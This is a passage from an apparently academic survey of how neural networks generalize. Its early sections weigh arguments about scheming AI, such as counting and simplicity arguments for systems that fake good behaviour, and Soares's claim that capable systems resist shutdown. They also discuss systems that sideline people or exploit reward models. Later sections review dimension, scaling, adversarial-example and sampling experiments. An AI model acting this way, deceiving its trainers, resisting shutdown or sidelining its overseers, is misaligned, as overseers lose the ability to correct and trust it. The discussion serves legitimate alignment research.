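- describing the intended goal takes 30 bits;
- specifying that a goal is long-term takes 20 bits;
- specifying which long-term goal it is takes another 15.

Each long-term goal is then 5 bits longer than the intended one, and so 1/32 as probable. But there are 2^15 of them, so their combined probability is 2^(-20), or 1,024 times that of the intended goal. Hubinger therefore draws the opposite lesson from deep learning's success. A learner biased towards simple strategies over memorization may also be biased towards scheming, if scheming is a simple strategy that produces a lot of rewarded behaviour.

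The argument is valid if every long-term goal leads to scheming and the schemer's extra reasoning takes no extra bits. It assumes a version of the simplicity-bias account in which a network's prior resembles that of random programs. One co-author of the essay saw no reason to expect reasoning about such programs to apply to neural networks. This is a serious weakness, because the conclusion depends on a ten-bit difference that nobody has measured and that a different description language could reverse. On the implicit-regularization account, the combined probability of all schemers would matter less than which goals training can easily reach from its starting point.

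### Whether schemers have simpler goals

A related argument compares individual goals. If training favours simple algorithms, it may favour schemers, because a schemer can have the simplest possible long-term goal, whereas other systems need a goal that fits their training. Carlsmith thinks this advantage is probably tiny. As with the battery and the corner, a goal only has to point to a concept that the system already represents. With 2^50 concepts, an efficient code needs at most 50 bits on average to identify one. At one parameter per bit, a schemer would save about 50 parameters out of a trillion.

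Whether 50 bits is small depends on why simplicity matters. Carlsmith finds one explanation most convincing: a simpler algorithm leaves more parameters free for earning reward, and 50 parameters are negligible for that purpose. On the simplicity-bias account, however, 50 bits correspond to prior odds of about 10^15 to 1. If both systems earn full reward, no training example would reverse those odds. Carlsmith does not assume that training selects systems in proportion to their simplicity. If training does, his estimate is reassuring only if the schemer's extra reasoning takes a similar number of bits to describe.

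Such strong selection for simplicity would also lead to odd predictions. If maximizing hydrogen were the simplest long-term goal, a system trained to collect coins might end up with that goal, which Carlsmith finds implausible. One could reply that concepts that matter in training are simpler to point to, but that would also make the intended goal and the reward simpler to point to.

Belrose and Pope think the known biases of networks make scheming less likely. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour abruptly when subtle cues suggest it could escape. Networks also behave like collections of shallower networks, which would struggle with the chains of reasoning that scheming seems to involve. These tendencies may make scheming harder to learn, but networks overcome them in other tasks. For example, the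 word "not" can reverse an instruction, and language models usually respond correctly.

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so they can reason for much longer than a single pass through the network allows. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* accepts that the extra reasoning that scheming requires would probably not prevent such models from scheming, but argues that their written reasoning stays close to human text, in which people who try hard to solve mathematics problems are rarely schemers. Models learn most of what they know from pretraining on human text. In DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, the later reinforcement learning added so little that a few megabytes of transcripts could convey it. The essay lowers its estimate of the probability of scheming from about 25% to about 15% for the first systems that could speed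 up alignment research tenfold.

This reply assumes path dependence, in the sense that later training keeps the model close to where pretraining left it. The reply is weaker if reinforcement learning becomes extensive enough to change how the model reasons.

Path dependence could favour schemers too. Carlsmith describes an argument in which a system with some imperfect goal comes to understand its training. Gradient descent may then change its goal to the nearest one that earns full reward, and if schemer-like goals are common, one may be close by. But gradient descent works in small steps that each have to improve reward, and the intended goal may be just as close. Belrose and Pope's criticism does not address this argument, which fits the implicit-regularization account and does not require a preference for simple goals.

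*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests another route to deception, which fits the compositionality account. Networks tend to learn robust high-level concepts, and goals that refer to such concepts could extend to longer periods than those in training. The paper considers this route anywhere from very unlikely to plausible, depending on the model's inductive biases and how people use it.

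### Whether values generalize as well as skills

Even a system that is not scheming can apply its values badly in new situations. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* treats this as a separate problem from scheming, in which a system fakes good behaviour.

In 2022, Nate Soares argued that an AI system's capabilities will generalize further than its alignment, meaning its tendency to pursue what people want. In his view, many training environments teach the same lessons about accurate thinking and effective planning, because the same logic applies in all of them. He compares this shared pull to a well that capable systems slide into. A system's abilities don't determine what it uses them for, however, and he sees nothing comparable drawing it towards human aims. A highly capable system also has a reason to resist being shut down, since that would interfere with almost any goal.

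Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but people acquired a liking for food and sex, and once they were clever enough they invented condoms, which let them have sex without having children. The analogy shows that a process can produce abilities that are later used in ways that don't serve its objective, but it is a single case. As Soares acknowledges, developers can also foresee such problems and adjust their training, which natural selection could not do.

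His argument assumes something like the compositionality account, in which one part of the system plans and another specifies the target. If skills and goals are combined in context-dependent habits, as Belrose and Pope believe, the target can't vary independently of the planning. A situation that breaks the system's values may then break its skills too. The manifold account also predicts that both will fail far from the training data.

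Values may instead generalize further than skills. Judging whether an outcome is good is usually easier than bringing it about, just as checking a proof is usually easier than finding one. People often discuss their values, so a language model can learn about them from ordinary text. Reward models, which score another model's outputs, can work well even when they add only a small component to an existing language model. A cautious system can also treat unfamiliar outcomes as bad, but caution alone does not enable it to achieve anything.

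This is good evidence that a model can learn what people value, and on the simplicity-bias account, learning those values also makes a goal that points to them simpler. But a model can represent a value without acting on it. Soares expected language models to answer moral questions as well as they answer other questions, and did not think this was much evidence about what more capable systems would pursue. A reward model that judges ordinary outputs well can also make mistakes that a stronger system learns to exploit.

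A more recent argument for Soares's conclusion is that networks do favour simple functions, but that this bias helps them learn skills more than values. One reason is that many tasks reward general skill, but few reward the intended values. A system that learns to write code from a faulty grader may still become a better programmer. If it instead learns to deceive the grader, it also becomes more skilled, but its values get worse. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* makes the related point that training selects against the motivation to follow instructions when a system can earn more reward by disobeying them, although other influences may still favour that motivation.

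The other reason is that experience corrects mistaken beliefs but not mistaken values. An employee who has the wrong address for the office arrives at the wrong building and notices. An employee whose aim is to follow a colleague might end up at the colleague's dentist and see no mistake, because that aim was met. Better reasoning would help the employee correct the address but not the aim. An employee who wanted to have the aims the employer intended would look for such errors, but training would first have to instil that wish.

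Carlsmith makes a similar point about simplicity. A preference for simple functions may help networks because patterns in the world tend to be simple. But unless there are objective moral facts, there is no true goal that the same preference could help them learn.

The point about correction seems right and does not depend on any of the four accounts. It implies that errors in values can persist, but not how large they are initially. The point about rewards concerns the training data, and its importance depends on how the learner uses that data. A Bayesian learner might need only a few correctly rewarded examples to tell two goals apart, as in the mazes, whereas training that maximizes average reward can neglect those examples.

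Developers can also change the training data. *Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes training on many more ethical decisions, including whether to evade human control and what to do if given the chance to run the world. It warns that this training could backfire if it amounts to lying to a highly intelligent system.

### Simpler stand-ins for human values

A learner can also acquire the wrong values even when the data specify the right ones. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues imagine a constitution and thousands of pages of specifications that together single out one way of behaving, so that only this behaviour achieves the lowest possible loss. With limited data, a learner can still learn a cruder rule that ignores some exceptions, if the rule's learning coefficient, λ, is low enough to outweigh its higher loss.

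Suppose that one example in 10,000 involves an exception, and that the cruder rule assigns a probability of 0.7% to the right answer in those cases. Its average loss is about 0.0005 higher. If its λ is 50 lower, a Bayesian learner prefers it until the training set reaches about 1.4 million examples, of which about 140 involve exceptions. Doubling the share of exceptions would roughly halve the number of examples needed.

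More data can therefore correct this error, though not a preference for a schemer that earns full reward. The correction may not last, however. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues warn that developers often compress models to run on phones or robots, which sacrifices some accuracy for simplicity and could make the problem worse.

They also worry about patterns in the data that nobody wants a system to act on. For example, a superhuman system might learn that people make comparatively poor decisions and sideline them without openly contradicting them. Seeking resources or influence helps with many goals, so training might strongly reinforce that pattern too. These examples are more speculative than the argument about crude rules, because the formula does not show that such patterns would become goals.

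The argument relies on singular learning theory's version of the simplicity-bias account, so it too depends on how closely gradient descent resembles Bayesian learning. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out that in reinforcement learning, a system's actions also affect which data it sees, so a theorem about independent examples does not directly apply.

On the implicit-regularization account, a system might learn the crude rule early and keep it even after the data favour the more accurate one. Alternatively, it might start from pretraining with something close to the intended values and never learn the crude rule. The compositionality account suggests that the gap in λ could be small if the model already has the concepts that the exceptions involve. On the manifold account, the system's behaviour far from the data might not follow either rule. Nobody knows how large the gap in λ is for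 human values, so the formula describes a possible failure but cannot be used to estimate its likelihood.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that alignment requires a scientific understanding of how data shape a model's internal structure. They acknowledge that practical methods might continue to be enough, since developers have made great progress without this understanding. They reply that engineers also built early steam engines by trial and error, but needed thermodynamics to make them safe at higher pressures.

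### Whether inductive bias is too low-level a notion

Learning theorists study inductive bias in terms of description lengths, volumes of weight settings and the paths that training takes. One objection is that these concepts are too low-level to settle questions about scheming. Researchers can estimate the complexity of a function of seven binary inputs, but nobody knows how to estimate the complexity of "behaves well until it can seize power".

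The objection applies to both sides, since a preference for short programs does not directly imply that networks favour scheming, and a preference for slowly changing functions does not directly imply that they avoid it. It also applies to the use of λ in the argument about human values, at least until someone can estimate λ for the competing values. It applies less to Soares's argument, which does not rely on a particular measure of simplicity, but for the same reason that argument gives no estimate of how strongly training favours one goal over another.

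Inductive bias in the broad sense still matters, but researchers can study its effects directly by training models and observing which tendencies they acquire, without first deriving those tendencies from a theory of simple functions. Any explanation they find would have to be consistent with what such theories get right. A reader of *The behavioral selection model* objects that counting arguments are valid only if they account for the network's prior. For schemers, this would mean taking all the weight settings that fit the training data and estimating what share of their prior probability belongs to schemers, and neither side of the debate offers such an estimate.

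## Measurements of data and trained networks

The manifold and compositionality accounts both assume structure that researchers can look for directly by estimating the dimension of a dataset, mapping the inputs that a network assigns to a concept, or tracing the computations inside a trained network.

### Intrinsic dimension from neighbouring points

A dataset's intrinsic dimension is the dimension of the surface on which the data lie. Most estimates use the distances between neighbouring points. On a d-dimensional surface, the number of points within a distance r of a given point grows like r^d. Doubling r multiplies that number by four on a flat sheet and by about a million in 20 dimensions, so in high dimensions a point's nearest neighbours are all almost equally far away. The logarithm of the ratio between the distances to the second-nearest and nearest neighbours averages 1/d, so if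 the second neighbour is typically about 5% farther away than the first, the dimension is about 20.

In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) applied a version of this method that uses 3 to 20 neighbours.

| Dataset | Numbers per image | Estimated dimension |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 7–13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13–26 |
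| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26–43 |

The method for estimating dimension was tested on artificial pictures of one dog breed, made by an image generator with only some of its inputs free to vary. The dimension of such pictures cannot exceed the number of free inputs. With ten free inputs, the estimates were near ten. With 64 or 128, they were only between 20 and 32. The method therefore tends to underestimate high dimensions, and the true figure for ImageNet could be well above 43.

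Other methods give very different estimates. Three alternatives gave 7, 11 and 96 dimensions for CIFAR-10, although Pope and colleagues found that these methods did worse on the artificial pictures. Kiani and colleagues used a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise, and estimated about 97 dimensions for MNIST. Shrinking the digits to 12 by 12 pixels lowered their estimate to about 30. These differences matter because the dimension appears in an exponent in the earlier formula. With r = 1, reaching a squared error of 0.1 takes about 30,000 examples in 7 dimensions and more than 10^49 in 97.

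Comparisons made with a single method are more informative. When Pope and colleagues trained classifiers to tell two dog breeds apart, pictures with more free inputs required more training examples, while enlarging the pictures from 16 by 16 to 256 by 256 pixels made almost no difference. Real datasets with higher dimension usually required more examples too. However, low dimension is not enough for a network to generalize, since the photographs in the random-label experiment had the same dimension with random labels as with true ones.

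### Predicting scaling exponents

A network's loss often falls roughly as N^(-α), where N is its number of parameters. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) derives α from the dimension d of the surface on which the data lie. Dividing this surface into N cells makes each cell about N^(-1/d) wide. Within a cell, a ReLU network's linear fit to a smooth function has an error of about the cell's width squared. The squared error is then about N^(-4/d), so α should be 4/d.

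This worked well for networks that learned to imitate randomly generated networks with 2 to 19 inputs, and for small classifiers on CIFAR-10. It worked less well for GPT-2, an early language model. The published exponent of 0.076 implies about 53 dimensions, but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90 in the model's activations. They note that 4/d is only a lower bound on the exponent, because a target with extra structure can be easier to learn. In one test, the target was the sum of a function of three inputs and a function of six others. The measured dimension was about the total for both functions, but because of the target's compositional structure, the loss fell at the rate expected for the six-input function alone.

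Havrilla and Liao (2024), in *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks*, report a closer fit for language. Their theory predicts that loss falls as a power of the amount of data, with exponent 2/(2+d), where d is the data's intrinsic dimension. They trained small models on three text and code datasets and observed exponents between 0.1 and 0.15, all within 0.02 of the prediction. But the agreement depends on dimension estimates of roughly 13 to 20. With the 90 dimensions measured for GPT-2, the formula would give about 0.02. The two teams used different estimators. Sharma and Kaplan had found that the estimator Havrilla and Liao later used gave lower values in GPT-2's later layers, and those values were probably too low.

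The implied dimension also depends on the assumed smoothness. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) converts exponents to dimensions with 2/α instead of 4/α and warns that the resulting values are only order-of-magnitude estimates. Its formula would halve GPT-2's implied dimension to about 26.

Recent measurements inside language models cluster around 20 dimensions. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) finds peaks of 19 to 22 in six models, and *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) finds 20 to 25 for the paths that activations follow during reasoning. Part of this agreement may come from the method, because the first paper used the two-neighbour estimator, which Sharma and Kaplan consider fairly accurate only up to about 20 dimensions. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) finds a wider range, from 5 to 38, and calls dimension a weak proxy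 for how well a model generalizes.

A newer theory predicts the exponents for language without using dimension at all. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, start from two measurable properties of text, which consists of tokens (words or pieces of words):

- The correlation between tokens n places apart falls like n^(-β).
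- The uncertainty about the next token, given the previous n, approaches its limit like n^(-γ).

Sampling noise in P training tokens is about P^(-1/2), so a model can detect correlations only up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)). If the model makes good use of the context within that distance, its excess loss falls like P^(-γ/(2β)). For TinyStories, a dataset of simple machine-written stories, β is 0.88 and γ is 0.325, so the predicted exponent is 0.185. Ten times as much data should let the model use context 3.7 times as long and reduce its excess loss by about 35%. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141. The measured learning curves were consistent with both predictions.

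This is stronger evidence than a fit based on an uncertain dimension, because Cagnetta and colleagues measured both properties independently of the learning curves they predict. But the theory assumes that networks learn quickly from the context within reach, and the researchers expect shallow networks and kernel methods to fail at this because of the curse of dimensionality. The theory therefore predicts how fast deep networks improve once they have escaped the curse, but doesn't explain how they escape it. The tests also covered contexts of only a few tens of tokens. On TinyStories, which both teams used, Havrilla and Liao measured an exponent below 0.15, so the exponent seems to depend on how one trains the models and fits the curve.

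### Whether token embeddings form a manifold

A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. Robinson, Dey and Chiang tested whether these embeddings lie on a manifold in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025). For each token, they counted how many other embeddings lie within a distance r of its own. On a manifold that does not curve too sharply, a plot of the logarithm of this count against the logarithm of r is a straight line whose slope is the manifold's dimension. A significant change of slope is evidence against a manifold at that token.

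In four models with vocabularies of 32,000 to 50,000 tokens, between 33 and 68 tokens failed the test. Many were fragments of words or could occur only at the start of a word. One failure is enough to reject a smooth manifold, but the manifold account needs only approximate low-dimensional structure, and only about 0.1% of tokens failed. The test cannot distinguish a sharp point from strong curvature, and passing it does not show that a token's surroundings are smooth.

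The estimated dimension also varied greatly from token to token, which is a more serious problem for the account. At short distances in one model, Mistral 7B, a quarter of the tokens had estimates of 9 or less and another quarter had 220 or more. A learning rate based on a single dimension doesn't describe such data well. Still, embeddings are part of the trained model, and its inputs are whole sequences of tokens, so irregular embeddings don't establish what the space of natural text looks like. Robinson and colleagues predict that prompts containing the irregular tokens will produce less stable responses, but leave the experiment to future work.

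### The inputs a network assigns to a concept

A low-dimensional dataset does not guarantee that a network's concepts are equally narrow. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs that it assigns to the class with high confidence, usually above 90%. To sample this set for the class "cat", they proceed as follows:

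1. Start from an image of random noise.
2. Change the pixels slightly in the direction that most increases the network's confidence in "cat".
3. Move any pixel that has left the permitted range back to its limit.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the confidence passes the threshold.

The first measure of the samples' dimension is the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the variances along the principal directions. It equals 10 if the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others. The second measure is the two-neighbour estimate, which gives only a lower bound here because an accurate value would require a number of samples exponential in the dimension.

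The participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a standard CIFAR-10 classifier with 94.78% accuracy, and about 10 for real photographs of a single class. The two-neighbour estimates were at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. The gap was similar for an ImageNet classifier, which had more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, compared with about 20 for photographs.

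The researchers also tested CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. They required a score of 0.6, although real photographs typically score only about 0.3 against a vague description such as "an image of a cat". The images that reached 0.6 looked like noise and had a participation ratio above 135,000. Replacing the description with random letters gave much the same result, so the size of the region does not depend on the text's meaning.

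Salvatore and colleagues call this gap exponential misalignment, because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. However, their comparison with people is indirect. The human figure comes from photographs in a dataset, and people would also recognize a cat in many other images, including a photograph with a little noise in every pixel. The network's samples all began as noise, and uniform noise already has a participation ratio close to 3,072. The figure of 3,060 mainly shows that almost any image of noise has a nearby image that the network confidently calls a cat. This is still a large difference from human vision, since people see no cat in those nearby images.

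### Dimension and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input changed too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a network misclassify it. If the region for "cat" fills nearly all of image space, a photograph of a dog should be close to it. Salvatore and colleagues illustrate this with a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in the space of images made up of D numbers. Each dimension the ellipsoid lacks adds 1/6 to its expected squared distance from a random image. For CIFAR-10, where D is 3,072, the expected squared distance is about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid and about 50 for a full-dimensional one. Between two random images, it is 512.

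The researchers then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks that differed in robust accuracy. This is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a set of strong attacks, which can change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds, and the search from random noise travelled farther to reach them. Even the most robust networks' manifolds had participation ratios of about 250, far above the 10 for photographs.

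In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, the search produced a few recognizable samples. They showed horses, dogs and deer, classes with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. In a network with 43.21% robust accuracy, the ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016 and the samples were unrecognizable. The main trends also held for a set of ImageNet networks.

This is good evidence that dimension and fragility are correlated, but the networks differed in many other ways. Networks usually become robust through adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data and makes the output less sensitive to small changes. That alone would make the search move farther from its starting noise, which could lower the measured dimension. Low dimension might then be a result of robustness instead of its cause. Salvatore and colleagues also cite findings of adversarial examples on the data manifold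 itself, so the directions that training leaves unconstrained cannot explain all adversarial examples.

### Goals that refer to learned concepts

These results are relevant to any goal that a system defines through a learned concept. Suppose a household robot chooses actions by how confidently its network classifies the expected camera image as a tidy room. If the robot considers only ordinary ways of cleaning, the network's scores will probably match the owner's judgment. But a much wider search might find that a certain pattern of stickers on the lens scores higher than any clean room. Searching for noise images that a network classifies as cats is a simple version of the same process.

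The arguments about simple goals in the previous section leave this problem out. A system may need only 50 bits to point to a concept, but it points to its own version of that concept, which can include inputs that people would reject. The measurements also complicate the manifold account's prediction that behaviour far from the data will often be incoherent. The robot's concept may be unreliable there while its planning still works, and the robot would then competently pursue the wrong outcome.

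It is unclear how far this applies to real agents. A robot cannot set each pixel separately, and most arrangements of a room produce natural-looking images. Salvatore and colleagues studied image models, not agents, but they expect language models to have a similar weakness, where exponentially many meaningless sequences make a given next token likely. The risk should be greatest when a system has detailed control over the input to the learned concept, as when a language model writes text for a reward model to score.

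### Circuits for addition, cars and dogs

The most direct evidence for the compositionality account comes from tracing how the parts of a trained network work together. Two older results are especially clear.

In 2022, Power and colleagues trained small transformers on modular arithmetic. In the standard version of the task, the network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. It trains on perhaps 30% of the possible pairs and soon memorizes them, but does no better than chance on the rest. Much later, its accuracy on the held-out pairs jumps to nearly 100%, although its training error was already close to its minimum.

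Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 what such a network had learned. It places each number at an angle on a circle, so that adding numbers becomes adding angles, and it uses trigonometric identities to combine the two inputs a and b. It then scores each possible answer c by

cos(2πk(a + b - c)/113)

for several whole numbers k, and adds up the scores. For 100 + 20, the correct answer is 7, where every cosine equals 1. With k = 1, the wrong answer 8 scores 0.998, which is almost as high. With k = 40, however, it scores about -0.61, so a few values of k together are enough to single out the right answer. The circular arrangement is absent early in training and appears at around the time the held-out accuracy jumps.

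In 2020, Olah and colleagues described circuits in a more realistic network, the ImageNet classifier InceptionV1. One of its units responds to dog heads and has strong connections from units that respond to eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. A unit for cars combines units for windows, car bodies and wheels when these parts appear in the right places. Many of these circuits share edge detectors, so the network has reusable parts like those in the compositional theorems.

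Finding such a circuit shows that the structure is present, and disabling parts of the circuit can show that the network depends on it, as experiments did for the addition circuit. Neither result shows that compositional structure makes networks generalize. The memorizing and trigonometric solutions both fit the training pairs, and describing the trigonometric one does not explain why training eventually moved to it. Explaining that requires experiments that change one factor and hold the others fixed, as the altered version of the Random Hierarchy Model did for correlations in the data.

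### Are legible circuits a selected sample?

Researchers are more likely to publish a circuit if they can understand it. The addition network was small and trained with heavy regularization, and the convolutional layers of InceptionV1 restrict which units can connect. These features make a network easier to interpret, so these successes may be weak evidence about the many networks that look disorganized inside.

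Defenders of the compositionality account reply that researchers may fail to find structure because their tools are inadequate. In 2017, Jonas and Kording applied standard methods from neuroscience to a microprocessor running Atari games, and the methods failed to reveal how it worked, although it was certainly executing programs. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats messy networks as a refutation. But if defenders discount illegible networks for this reason, they cannot treat a few legible ones as strong evidence for the account. In a better test, researchers would choose the networks and behaviours in advance and report what share of them they could explain.

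Evidence that does not depend on reading individual circuits avoids some of this selection. A model that treats data as built from hierarchical parts predicts an abrupt change partway through generation in diffusion models. Favero confirmed this for both images and text, which is evidence that natural data has compositional structure. Favero also found that certain directions in the weight space of large pretrained models correspond to particular tasks, so researchers can edit what a model does by adding or subtracting these directions.

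Goals are harder to locate than tasks. An agent may have redundant representations of its goals, like the maze-solving network that Mini and colleagues studied. A circuit diagram that covers only some of the copies could then mislead researchers about what the agent will pursue once the other copies control its behavior.

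## Experiments that replace gradient descent with random sampling

The simplicity-bias and implicit-regularization accounts differ on whether a random choice among the weight settings that fit the training data would generalize as well as a trained network. Guess and check tests this by drawing random weights until some setting fits every training example. It doesn't follow an optimization path, so if the networks it finds generalize, they do so because of the architecture, the distribution of the random weights and the data.

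Random sampling is difficult because it takes so much compute. If a network guessed each label uniformly at random, it would fit 16 two-class examples about once in 65,536 draws and 32 examples about once in 4.3 billion. For 600 examples in ten classes, the odds would be one in 10^600. Random networks don't produce labels this way, but the compute needed to sample one that fits also grows exponentially with the number of examples.

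### A tie that depended on the starting weights

Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis in 2022 after a comparison of this kind. Their sampled and trained networks had similar test accuracy at similar levels of training loss, so they concluded that gradient descent plays only a secondary role in generalization. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and traced the similar accuracy to two choices in the experiment.

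The results of these comparisons depend partly on the size of the starting weights. Chiang and colleagues drew every weight uniformly between -1 and 1, a wider range than practitioners normally use. Peleg and Hein did the same with small convolutional networks for distinguishing handwritten 0s from 7s, using 16 training images. The sampled networks averaged 82.8% accuracy on new images and the trained ones 83.6%. With a standard initialization, which adjusts the weights to the size of each layer, the trained networks reached 96.3%, while the accuracy of the sampled ones hardly changed. Large weights produce large outputs, so the loss is almost zero as soon as a network classifies every training image correctly. The gradient then almost vanishes, and training stalls with the decision boundary still close to some of the images.

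This is unusually clear evidence for implicit regularization. Changing the scale of the starting weights normally changes the prior too, which makes the test ambiguous. But these networks had ReLU units and no bias terms, so multiplying all the weights in a layer by a positive number changes the size of the outputs without changing any classifications. The prior over classifiers therefore stayed the same, and only the path of training changed.

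The other choice was how to compare losses. Scaling up the weights of a network that fits its data can bring its loss arbitrarily close to zero, so Chiang and colleagues divided each network's output by the product of its layers' weight norms before computing the loss. That product is a loose upper limit on how steeply the output can change with the input, and how loose it is depends on the network's width. At a fixed normalized loss, wider sampled networks seemed to generalize better. The trend reversed when Peleg and Hein instead divided by the steepest slope they found at the actual images. Peleg and Hein therefore based their main conclusions on average test accuracy, which needs no normalization.

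By that measure, extra width helped trained networks but made little difference to sampled ones. Extra depth made sampled networks worse and didn't help trained ones, so Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture. They also started gradient descent from networks found by guess and check. These already fitted every training image, yet further training improved their test accuracy in almost every case. The volume hypothesis therefore fails for these tasks, but they had only two classes and at most 32 training examples, because sampling would have taken too much computation on larger tasks.

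### Estimating volumes without guessing

Physicists face a similar problem when they count the arrangements of a material that have a certain energy, because random arrangements almost never have it. The Wang-Landau algorithm, published in 2001, estimates such counts even when they differ by many orders of magnitude. In *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, Zhang (2022) applied the algorithm to a small network that learned to classify points on spirals. Among the parameter settings with no training errors, those that filled the most volume had very high test accuracy, and adding layers raised it further.

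*High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined the algorithm with molecular dynamics, which moves the weights as if they were particles subject to forces. At low training loss, the weight settings that filled the most volume generally did better on the four tasks studied than networks trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The advantage was larger in narrower networks, and in one task it disappeared once the network was wide enough.

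*Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* reports an even larger advantage for networks that generalize long after they have memorized their training data, like the modular-addition network described earlier. It compares them to a liquid that cools too fast and becomes glass, because gradient descent lowers the loss so quickly that it traps the network in a solution that does not generalize. A simple optimizer based on Wang-Landau sampling removed the delay in generalization. The path of gradient descent can therefore hurt generalization as well as help it, so evidence that the path matters does not by itself show that the path explains generalization.

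### From 30 to 600 training images

The experiments that counted against the volume hypothesis used very small training sets. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suspected that the small size explained the conflict, so they tested sets of 30, 300 and 600 images. The images were digits from MNIST or clothing from Fashion-MNIST, with equal numbers from each of ten classes.

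Every weight in their networks was either 1 or -1, so the number of possible settings was finite. The base network, which was the smallest, had a convolutional layer, a hidden layer of 64 units and an output layer. Its 75,958 weights had about 10^22,866 possible settings. A deeper version had a second convolutional layer and 76,282 weights. A wider version had 128 hidden units and 151,862 weights.

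The quantity to estimate is g(A, Q), the number of weight settings that classify A training images and Q test images correctly. The algorithm takes a random walk through the settings:

1. Set the estimate of g to 1 for every pair (A, Q).
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, usually between three and nine, and compute the new pair (A′, Q′).
3. Accept the change with probability g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′), or always if this ratio is above 1. Otherwise, undo it.
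4. Multiply the estimate for the current pair by a factor f, which starts at about 2.718.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the walk has visited all pairs about equally often. Then replace f with its square root, reset the visit counts and continue, until f is almost exactly 1.

Suppose that, among the settings that fit the training images, 75% test accuracy is a thousand times as common as 80%. An ordinary random walk would spend a thousand times as long at 75% as at 80%. Step 3 makes the visits equal only if the estimates also differ by a factor of a thousand, so equal visits indicate that the estimated ratios are right. To save computation, Pakman and colleagues considered only settings with at most five training errors and with test accuracies inside a range ten percentage points wide. Even so, the longest run took 645 hours.

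For the settings with no training errors, the counts fell so steeply on either side of their peak that a randomly sampled setting would almost certainly land near it. The table compares the test accuracy at this peak ("Sampled") with the average accuracy of networks trained by gradient descent on all the images at once (GD) or on small batches (SGD). Both GD and SGD used the Adam optimizer and a method for training binary weights. All figures are percentages.

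| Images | Network | MNIST: Sampled | MNIST: GD | MNIST: SGD | Fashion: Sampled | Fashion: GD | Fashion: SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Base | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| 30 | Deeper | 29.5 | 55.2 | 46.2 | 32.4 | 53.6 | 49.9 |
| 30 | Wider | 30.9 | 59.5 | 58.0 | 33.4 | 61.2 | 59.0 |
| 300 | Base | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 69.4 |
| 300 | Deeper | 70.5 | 78.8 | 77.0 | 61.5 | 72.8 | 67.6 |
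| 300 | Wider | 68.7 | 84.1 | 83.6 | 62.0 | 77.5 | 76.9 |
| 600 | Base | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 75.7 |
| 600 | Deeper | 72.9 | 85.5 | 80.0 | 65.6 | 71.0 | 72.4 |
| 600 | Wider | 77.1 | 89.0 | 87.3 | 68.1 | 79.6 | 79.8 |

Gradient descent led sampling by an average of 26.8 percentage points with 30 images, 13.6 with 300 and 10.7 with 600. All twelve gaps between sampling and a training method were smaller with 600 images than with 30, but none closed, and four widened between 300 and 600.

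Pakman and colleagues conclude that the bias of gradient descent is essential when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. With few training images, the parameter settings that fit them vary widely in test accuracy, and gradient descent finds unusually good ones. With more images, the range of test accuracies narrows for every network and dataset they tested.

The trend is less clear in the error rates. With 30 MNIST images, the base network made 1.7 times as many errors under sampling as under GD. With 600 images, it made 2.2 times as many. This ratio rose for all three networks on MNIST and fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST. Part of the gap on MNIST may therefore have shrunk only because both methods were approaching 100% accuracy.

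These results also don't fully explain why sampling did better than SGD in the experiments of Yang and colleagues. Pakman and colleagues describe those experiments as having plenty of data, but in their own, sampling still did worse with 600 images. Width may also matter, since Yang and colleagues found that sampling had a larger advantage in narrower networks. The two studies also used different kinds of weights and different sampling methods, so only an experiment that varies these factors one at a time could show why the results differ.

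### What theorems add about width and depth

The theorems of Alexander and colleagues on matrix factorization also give rates. With Gaussian weights, the difference between drawing weights without looking at the data and using guess and check shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k as the width k grows. In the normalized linear case, the probability that guess and check generalizes badly falls at least as fast as 1/d as the depth d grows. In small experiments on recovering five-by-five matrices from 15 measurements, sampling got worse with width and better with depth, as predicted, while gradient descent did well throughout for the activation functions that the width theorem covers.

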